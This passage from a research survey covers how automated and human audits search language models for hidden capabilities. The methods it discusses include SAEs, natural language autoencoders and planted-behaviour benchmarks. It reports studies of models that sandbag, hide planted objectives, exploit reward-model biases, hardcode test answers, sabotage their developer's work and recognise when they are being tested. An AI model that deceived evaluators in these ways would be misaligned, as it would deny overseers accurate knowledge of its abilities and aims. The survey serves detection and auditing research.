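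Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept at the start. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the internal state, so it is not surprising that the raw state works better for detecting a known concept. However, an SAE gives researchers thousands of fairly precise candidates for concepts that nobody has named, while the raw state gives them no such list. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for detecting known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones. A later version of the paper, titled *Position*, makes the same argument and calls SAEs "especially powerful" for discovery.

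One of their main examples is a method for generating hypotheses, such as what makes people click on a headline. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. Another is research at Anthropic that traced how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Further experiments confirmed this.

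A third case is closer to a capability. Tjuatja and Neubig used an SAE-based method to compare two sizes of OLMo 2. The larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which few people would have thought to write a benchmark for.

The distinction is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs. The negative results come from large comparisons by other groups, while Peng and Movva helped develop the hypothesis method. Jiang and colleagues' results only partly fit the argument, because a language model was better at describing how film genres differ.

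Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery, because researchers can test each candidate afterwards. This holds for false candidates, which only take time to reject. But later tests can't catch concepts for which the SAE has no feature, or whose feature fails to activate on many of the relevant texts, because those concepts never become candidates.

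## Testing whether a cluster is a real capability

A cluster shows only that some prompts put a model into similar internal states. In the invented tide-table example, the scientist model tested its guess about finding periods by counting correct answers on 200 new series. A real search needs more checks, because a model can pass such a test without having the ability or fail it despite having it.

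### From a guess to a tested claim

A fuller test of the tide cluster would have six steps:

1. State the ability in words before looking at any scores. "The model can find the period of a noisy series of up to 200 numbers" is specific enough to be wrong, but "the model understands cycles" is not.
2. Write fresh tasks. The thirty prompts in the cluster suggested the guess, so they can't also confirm it. Tasks whose answers a program can compute are best, since automated judges tend to pass fluent wrong answers.
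3. Set a baseline. If every period lies between 5 and 14, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Always answering 7 will do better if many of the series are daily shop sales.
4. Rule out memorisation and leaked answers. Tide tables for real harbours are online, so the series should come from a random number generator. Layout can also reveal the answer. If each row of a table holds exactly one period, the model only has to count the columns.
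5. Vary the wording.
6. Change the internal state and see whether performance changes.

It can be hard to decide what counts as a leak. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By this standard, a prompt for the tide tasks could include a solved example, but probably not full instructions for the calculation.

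Researchers should also ask the question as a benchmark would. If the model does equally well, the ability is real but was never hidden.

The more wordings researchers try, the more likely a model without the ability is to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing under each of 20 wordings, and these chances are independent, it will pass under at least one of them 64% of the time. To avoid mistaking this luck for ability, researchers can choose the best wording on some of the tasks and score it on the others. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench*, which measured how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. They had nearly 22,000 possible combinations of up to five questions, drawn from a set of 20. They picked each model's best combination on a fifth of the transcripts and, in a check with four models, scored it on transcripts they had held back. Choosing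 questions for each model mattered, because a fixed set that earlier researchers had picked for GPT-4.1 understated other models' ability by up to 0.08 in AUC.

### Changing the internal state

If the cluster marks an ability, removing what its internal states have in common should damage that ability. A simple way to try this is to subtract the average state of matched prompts outside the cluster from the average state inside it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $v$, which a program can remove from any internal state $h$ while the model works on fresh tasks:

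$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

Removing the direction $v = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $h' = (0, 4)$. A drop in accuracy after the removal is weak evidence of a real capability by itself, because damaging a network almost anywhere can make it worse. The drop should be larger than after removing random directions, and performance on unrelated tasks should barely change.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used controls of this kind to recover an ability instead of damaging one. The researchers gave four open models multiple-choice questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They compared how the models' attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, varied together in the two conditions.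 Heads had fewer strong links to others in their group when the models had an incentive to answer wrongly. This happened for all four models and all four methods of grouping heads.

Next they switched off the heads that had lost the most links, which raised the suppressed accuracy. The increase was larger than the average increase for each of three kinds of control: heads chosen at random, heads from the same layers, and heads with similar numbers of links. Each control used 20 random sets. Accuracy under the honest instruction fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

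These controls make it unlikely that switching off an arbitrary group of heads would have worked as well. But to find the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues had to ask the same questions under an honest and a dishonest instruction, so they already knew that the models could answer. Someone testing a new cluster doesn't have a pair of instructions like this to compare.

### False finds among many clusters

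If a search tests 1,000 clusters at the 5% significance level and none of them marks a real ability, about 50 will still pass by chance. Someone will probably be able to think of a plausible ability that each one represents.

Most of the clusters that pass the test can be false positives even when some clusters are real. If 20 of the 1,000 mark abilities and the test detects a real one 80% of the time, about 16 real capabilities and 49 false ones will pass. A second test is well worth running, because testing these 65 again on new tasks would leave about 13 real capabilities and two or three false ones.

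The alternative is a stricter threshold, such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 clusters must pass at 0.005%. On 40 questions with four options each, a model has to get 16 right to pass at the 5% level and 22 right to pass at the corrected level. An ability that works half the time would often miss the stricter mark. With 200 questions, the corrected pass mark falls below 40%, so longer tests can make up for the correction.

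The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less severe. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

and accepts the first $k$ clusters. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share $q$ of the accepted clusters will be false. This suits a search whose finds will get further testing anyway.

These corrections only account for chance. A result caused by a leaked answer will pass at any threshold, and it will pass again on new tasks with the same leak.

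### What an empty search shows

If a share $r$ of prompts would reveal an ability, a search with $n$ independent prompts misses it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - r)^n .$$

If one prompt in 10,000 reveals the ability, a search of 5,000 prompts will miss it about 61% of the time. A search needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a search finds nothing. Setting the probability of a miss to 5% and solving for $r$ gives roughly $3/n$. After 5,000 prompts without a hit, the rate is below about 0.06%, or one prompt in 1,670, with 95% confidence. The ability could still appear about 600 times a day in a service that receives a million prompts a day.

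The calculation assumes that every prompt that can reveal the ability always does. If the ability shows in only 15% of answers to such prompts, as author identification did on Stevens's second day, and the search runs each prompt once, then 5,000 prompts miss it 93% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 200,000. The novelty filter, the clustering and the final test can each lose a real ability too. If each step keeps 70% of the real abilities that reach it, only about a third survive all three.

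Prompts from a language model are also rarely independent. If 5,000 prompts are ten variations each on 500 ideas, the bound may be closer to 0.6% than 0.06%. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts that the search sampled, so a bound from 5,000 English questions doesn't apply to questions in Welsh. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a hard-to-find prompt might still bring it out.

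### Putting internal states into words

People usually guess at a cluster's ability by reading its prompts, so they may miss anything that the text doesn't show. A tool that describes the internal states could suggest better guesses. In an early example, LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about activations. The activations came from conversations that opened with an instruction setting some property of the replies, such as that they involve quantum mechanics. That instruction supplied the correct answers for training.

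This approach needs activations whose content is already known, and the question can give away the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models on Pan and colleagues' data and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the models' scores by about 10%. The models also gave confident answers that were made up.

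The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer $V$ receives an internal state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to reproduce the state. Training minimizes

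$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 , \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h),$$

using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state $\bar h$ and 1 if it is perfect:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2} .$$

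The loss does not require $z$ to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

#### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA claimed that the text mentioned a source that it didn't mention. The rate of such errors was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to recognize them:

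- Statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about specific details.
- Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

They also checked whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

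These checks all concern statements about the text, which are easier to verify than statements about what the model is thinking. One experiment tested the latter by changing the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The experimenters replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into internal states, and steered the model along the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A search could test a cluster the same way, by editing the words for the supposed ability and measuring the change in performance.

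#### An audit with NLAs

In the main practical test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. In earlier work, researchers had trained this model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited known reward-model biases.

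Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. When agents could search only the pre-training data, which contained the documents about the invented study, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could also search the later training data, they mostly looked there for the cause, and the NLA raised their success rate. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test.

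The result depended on reading the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the network, where previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Output from an NLA at two-thirds of the model's depth mentioned specific habits but never the reward model. Someone searching for an unknown capability would not know which layer to choose, and training one NLA per layer would take a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

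### Searches with a known answer

A planted behaviour lets researchers measure how often a search fails. Greenblatt and colleagues planted whole capabilities, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training without the password.

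For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the experimenters had no good demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning still often worked, provided the model's first attempts were not too poor.

Further training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. The design partly solves this problem, because one demonstration cannot teach a model to program, and the model's performance with the password shows what it could already do. Somebody still has to name the task, so the method can confirm a suspected capability but not find an unsuspected one.

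#### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is the largest collection of planted behaviours for testing search tools. Its 56 main models are all based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

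An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent always had ordinary chat access and usually had one additional tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| A second model writes openings for the subject model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
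| A second model writes prompts that get the subject model to produce a user's message | 53.2% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the subject model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools generated many varied prompts, which is also the first stage of an automated search. When a tool required the agent to write the text openings itself, the agent succeeded no more often than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool.

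Tools that read or changed internal states did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. SAEs occasionally helped a great deal. The agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features, but in 15 of 16 when a second model wrote text openings.

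A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A search could fail in the same way if it forms a useful cluster but misjudges which capability to test for.

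The 14 behaviours are tendencies, so the success rates don't apply directly to capabilities. An agent can notice flattery in an ordinary answer, but it would have to give the model a suitable task to notice an unexpected skill.

#### A known list of topics

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested an automated search against an unusually complete list of known answers. They used Tulu-3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 topics that it learned to refuse or avoid. Limited to 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of these topics according to the paper's results table (a recall of 0.83), or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts.

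The two methods differed by only two topics on Tulu-3, which is too small a difference to show which is better. But the search found politically censored topics on DeepSeek-R1-70B that plain questioning did not. If Rager and colleagues had tested only Tulu-3, the search would have seemed to add little to plain questioning.

The final test also affected recall. At first the researchers checked each topic with a template such as "What do you think of [topic]?" This worked for fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as an incomplete one. They found these only after having the model write realistic requests for each topic. Both methods missed six topics, including requests for recommendations and users sharing a dream.

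### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

A success rate on planted behaviours is useful only if natural capabilities are about as hard to find. Greenblatt and Roger of Redwood Research planted behaviours because very few natural examples were known, and that scarcity also makes it difficult to compare how hard the two are to find.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas natural behaviours may be more diffuse. A search based on internal states could therefore detect traces of the training rather than the behaviour. A password-locked ability is also either fully available or almost absent, while a natural one may appear in 15% of answers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that their success in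 recovering password-locked abilities may not extend to models that underperform for reasons of their own.

But planted behaviours can also be harder to find. AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and natural capabilities usually have no such protection. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberate training may produce models that are harder to catch than those that arise by accident. Within AuditBench, average success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the models were made, so no single figure shows how hard planted behaviours are to find, let alone natural ones.

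Researchers could also test the search on natural capabilities that people have already found. For example, they could check whether a search of the GPT-4 base model finds author identification. The scientist model would also have to be old, because newer models have probably been trained on text about the discovery.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The tests described so far depend on the model performing as well as it can. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms, its low score would make a real capability look like a cluster with no capability behind it.

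A score below chance may be a sign that a model is hiding what it knows. The idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are exaggerating their symptoms. On 100 questions with four options, someone who guesses gets about 25 right and has a 2% chance of getting 16 or fewer. Someone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct ones. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks A will score 25%, which is also the average score from guessing.

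Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detection more fully. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. Using transcripts, prompts and simple detectors trained on internal states, it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

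Reading answers failed mainly because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a real weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. Detectors based on internal states did better, but the distracting habits also triggered them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

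That ambiguity matters less for a capability search than for detecting dishonesty. If one demonstration raises a model's score on a hard task from 20% to 80%, the model very probably already had the ability, whatever kept it from showing. But the demonstration has to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks did not work, so a search would need a demonstration for every cluster that failed its test.

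### Models that recognize a test

A model can selectively underperform on tests only if it can recognize them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is a particular problem for automated search because nearly all of the prompts are synthetic.

In a 2025 study of nine leading models, Needham and colleagues found that the models could tell test transcripts from real use with an AUC as high as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents. Apollo Research found the same year that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming.

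Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement in 2026 with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, though Anthropic has since released several newer models. The study also found a flaw in earlier measurements. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude to be more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. The scientist model's style could therefore affect whether a subject model judges a prompt to be a test.

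These studies asked models whether a transcript came from a test, but a model could answer correctly without ever considering the question while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 considers it unprompted, by applying an NLA to 50 random tokens of each answer. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of answers, and in seven of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. For real programming sessions, the figure was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

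The NLA's absolute numbers for test awareness are unreliable. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the NLA found less awareness than the model had expressed in words. But when the experimenters rewrote the prompts in 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed level in all of them, as expected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple detectors could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of all six models studied. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

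The cues that models use to recognize a test seem to depend on model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to explain their judgements about whether a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial details, such as made-up websites. In the largest models tested, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and more of the reasons involved recognizing a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. The reasons a model states may not be the real ones, but editing the prompts to remove such cues changed 48% of the judgements on average.

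Evaluation awareness could also distort the search before the final test. If the archive contains real conversations and the new prompts come from a scientist model, the new prompts may look unfamiliar mainly because they resemble tests. Clustering could then separate formal prompts from casual ones. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect. Using an archive of prompts from the same scientist model would make the comparison fairer.

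For the final test, researchers can write each task twice, once as an exam question and once as a request a real user might send. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help reading the result. A model that solves the casual version but fails the formal one has the ability, even though it would have failed the task on an ordinary benchmark.

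## Automated and manual search compared

No known study compares people with a full automated search for hidden capabilities. The closest evidence comes from audits in which human teams and AI agents investigated the same model for an objective that researchers had planted in it. Other studies compare people with agents on research problems, or human-written instructions with ones that a program found.

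### Terms of a fair comparison

A fair comparison of automated and manual search needs the same subject model, budget and access for both. Access is easy to get wrong because even background reading can affect the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave the auditing agent Petri different resources, such as a codebase or transcripts of the subject model on a related benchmark, and found that the behaviour Petri elicited could depend on which resources it had.

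Both sides also need the same rule for what counts as a find, and the judges should not know who reported each candidate. The experts' list should not be the answer key. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared language models with experts at finding errors in benchmarks. One official solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models caught this and the experts missed it, but the scoring counted such finds as disagreements with the experts. The researchers therefore describe their score as the rate of agreement with people, not as precision.

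The cost of checking candidates can decide which side looks better. If a search costs $C$ and reports $n$ candidates, each costing $c$ to check, and $v$ of them are real, then

$$\text{cost per verified find} = \frac{C + nc}{v} .$$

In this invented example, the automated search is cheaper when a check costs \$20 and more expensive when it costs \$50:

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | \$500 | \$6,000 |
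| Candidates reported | 200 | 12 |
| Verified finds | 10 | 8 |
| Share of false finds | 95% | 33% |
| Cost per verified find, at \$20 a check | \$450 | \$780 |
| Cost per verified find, at \$50 a check | \$1,050 | \$825 |

Discoveries per hour should be calculated separately for elapsed time and total working time, because many agents can run at once. The range of abilities found is harder to score, because the number of tasks can overstate it. For example, the 633 tasks in ACD's "quantum" clusters may test only a few abilities.

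Capabilities found by only one of the two searches show what the other missed, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way from two rounds of trapping. If automated search finds $a$ capabilities, manual search finds $b$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is $ab/m$. With 10 and 8 finds and 4 in common, the total would be 20. Together the searches have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that capabilities found by one search are no more likely than others to be found by the other. If both searches mostly find the easy ones, the true total is higher than the estimate.

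### People and agents auditing the same model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four human teams to investigate the model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used to test their NLA. The model's planted objective was to exploit 52 supposed biases in reward models. To succeed, a team had to use this objective to explain one of the model's odd habits and identify over 90% of the biases.

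| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Queries through an API only | Failed | Over 70 |

The key discovery was a small set of documents describing the biases, about one in every 10,000 documents in the teams' pre-training data. Teams 1 and 2 found them through an SAE feature. Team 3 had the model continue the opening of an invented private note, and the continuation mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when a search for two fictional names happened to turn up the documents.

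Team 3 never used the weights, so in practice its main advantage over team 4 was the training data. This suggests that access mattered a great deal, although team 4 consisted of outside researchers and the teams differed in size and background. Team 4 found fewer than 15% of the biased behaviours, even though the model would list all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study. Team 1's time of 1.5 hours also overstates the team's speed, because one researcher in New York solved the problem before most of the team in California had woken up. The organizers split the team in two only after that.

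Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of runs and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of this gain could come from extra attempts, since four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. But pooling findings also requires identifying the right answer among the wrong ones.

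All three human teams with similar access succeeded, a higher success rate than the agents had. But three teams is a small sample. If each team had only a 50% chance of success, all three would still succeed one time in eight. Anthropic had also developed the agents on the same challenge, which may have inflated their success rate. The agents used 2025 models, so a current agent would probably do better.

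#### A rough estimate of cost

Pay and computing rates from other projects allow a rough cost comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid human researchers \$150 an hour, while agents in an earlier Anthropic project cost about \$22 an hour each. At \$150 an hour, the three successful teams would have spent about \$2,100 per success. An agent that succeeds in 13% of runs needs nearly eight runs per success, so it would be cheaper than the teams if each run cost less than about \$280, which covers 12 to 13 hours at \$22 an hour. If a person also spent an hour checking every report from either side, the limit would fall to about \$146 per run, or under seven hours. Checking the agent's wrong reports could therefore cancel much of its cost advantage.

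Manual search also produces false positives. In the sandbagging audit, Taylor and colleagues gave the human team 160 person-hours for its first attempt. The team flagged four of the five models as sandbagging and was wrong about three of those four.

#### How an unknown ability differs

These audits are easier than a search for an unknown ability. The auditors knew that they were looking for something concerning, and in the second part of the challenge, they knew that a group of habits had a single cause. The training data also included an explicit statement of the answer. Someone looking for hidden capabilities usually has no such documents and cannot tell when the search is finished. The planted objective is also a tendency, so it can show in ordinary answers, as the behaviours in AuditBench can.

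### Agents with a score to improve

Agents look much stronger on problems where they can try to raise a score. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ways to train faults such as flattery and deception out of models, and gave the same problems to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

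Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were unequal. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best score from roughly 150 methods. Even if all 150 were equally good, noise alone would typically put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

In the earlier Anthropic project, researchers and AI agents tried to train a strong model using a weaker model's answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Nine agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about \$18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains did not carry over to a production model. A search for capabilities could fail the same way if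 its findings hold only for the tasks used to select them.

A search for hidden capabilities usually has no benchmark score to improve against, because nobody has written the benchmark. Chen and colleagues report this limit in their own agents, which lack such a score when a fault is unknown or rare. A search can instead score the novelty of internal states, but there is only weak evidence that more novel states reveal more abilities.

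### Automatic and human-written instructions

Programs have done well against people at finding the best wording for a known task. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer. A language model takes a few examples of a task and proposes instructions that could have produced them. The program tries each instruction on the subject model and keeps the highest-scoring one. On all 24 tasks in one collection, the chosen instructions did about as well as human-written ones, or better.

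OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), also shows the model earlier instructions with their scores, so that it can try to improve on them. The researchers tested it on the GSM8K mathematics problems with Google's PaLM 2-L:

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." (found by OPRO) | 80.2% |
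| "Let's think step by step." (written by people) | 71.8% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |

The last two instructions mean nearly the same thing, but their scores differ by 22 points, so a person who tried only the last one would have seriously underestimated the model. The comparison with the human-written phrase was uneven, because OPRO tried many candidates on this model while the human-written phrase was general-purpose. Current reasoning models work step by step without being told to, so these phrases probably matter much less now.

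Newer methods make better use of each failure. In GEPA, a 2025 method, a language model reads the record of an attempt, describes what went wrong, and rewrites the instruction. Its developers mainly compared it with reinforcement learning and other automatic methods, so it is less clear how GEPA compares with an expert who has the same time and budget.

All these programs need a task with known answers. They could help at the end of a search, when someone suspects an ability and wants the wording that brings it out, but they cannot identify which ability to look for.

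### What each side tends to find

Generated tests work well for covering skills that a model can name, and ACD's runs showed that these tests are cheap. People can also test with material that a generator lacks, such as the unpublished drafts that revealed truesight.

The best-documented capabilities that people have found did not depend on long, unstructured use. A model can identify an author, play better chess in an unusual format or work out where a photograph was taken within a single exchange. In these cases people contributed private material, an unusual format or the judgement that an answer was surprising. Long use did lead to a well-known discovery when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation in 2023, but this revealed a tendency rather than an ability.

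Agents can hold long conversations too. Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to explore OpenAI's models in thousands of simulated interactions, many of them long. In an earlier audit of Claude, the same agent found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations between copies of Claude drift towards mystical language. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had summaries of Petri's longer conversations, compared with 17 when it used ordinary chat.

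These examples are also tendencies, so they do not show that agents would notice an unexpected skill in a long conversation. Simulated users may differ from real ones, since someone who works with a model for months on their own project brings material and corrections that an agent would have to invent.

### Does a scientist model share the subject's blind spots?

Automated searches may miss some capabilities because each scientist model has its own tendencies when proposing tests. Another plausible explanation is that the scientist and subject models learned from similar text. If neither model's training text describes a skill, the scientist is unlikely to propose a test for it, even if the subject has it. The first explanation is simpler and fits the evidence at least as well.

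In the ACD experiments, the task categories depended mostly on which model was the scientist, not on which was the subject. Chen and colleagues' agents also strongly favored one kind of method against flattery, with 98% of their proposals training the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that already dominated the literature.

People are not clearly more original than agents. A language model rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42 for two of the faults, and the human ideas at 36 and 41. When Chen and colleagues told agents to accept only methods that a judge rated as novel, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66. A simple filter can evidently push a model beyond its first ideas, although the judge may underrate kinds of novelty that people would recognize.

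Agreement between models is hard to interpret. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from three model families checked 40 runs by AI agents for cheating, and all three cleared every run. The auditors may share a blind spot, or the agents may not have cheated. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, all five models agreed on an error that human experts had missed.

A direct test would use two scientist models and two subject models with planted capabilities. Let $m_{ij}$ be the share of capabilities that scientist $i$ misses in subject $j$, where scientist 1 and subject 1 are the same model, and likewise for 2. The extra misses that come from searching one's own model are

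$$s = \frac{m_{11} + m_{22} - m_{12} - m_{21}}{2} .$$

If the scientists miss 60% and 50% in their own models, and 45% and 55% in each other's, $s$ is 5 percentage points. Differences in the scientists' overall skill and the subjects' overall difficulty cancel out. If $s$ were near zero, a scientist from another developer would still add variety, but there would be no special reason to avoid pairing a model with itself.

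### Combining people and machines

It makes sense for people to supply starting points and private material, and for machines to vary the wording, count successes and repeat the tests. People can then judge which results are surprising, and machines can test those again on new tasks.

The best measurement of what a person adds to automated search comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, along with average scores and a written report. These clearly exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who then read selected transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

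Petri had found the evidence against the other two saboteurs, but the summary obscured it. If 1% of transcripts score 10 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which nobody would notice, although the highest-scoring transcripts would reveal the problem at once. An average would also hide an ability that appears under one prompt in a hundred. The automated ranking was just as necessary as reading the transcripts, because reading all of them in two hours would have left under four seconds for each. Scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful for choosing which ones to read.

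The result comes from one expert and five models, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the harmless versions behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their scores alone against the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the expert might have contributed less in a real audit. The expert did not try the task without Petri, so the experiment does not measure how much the agent helped.

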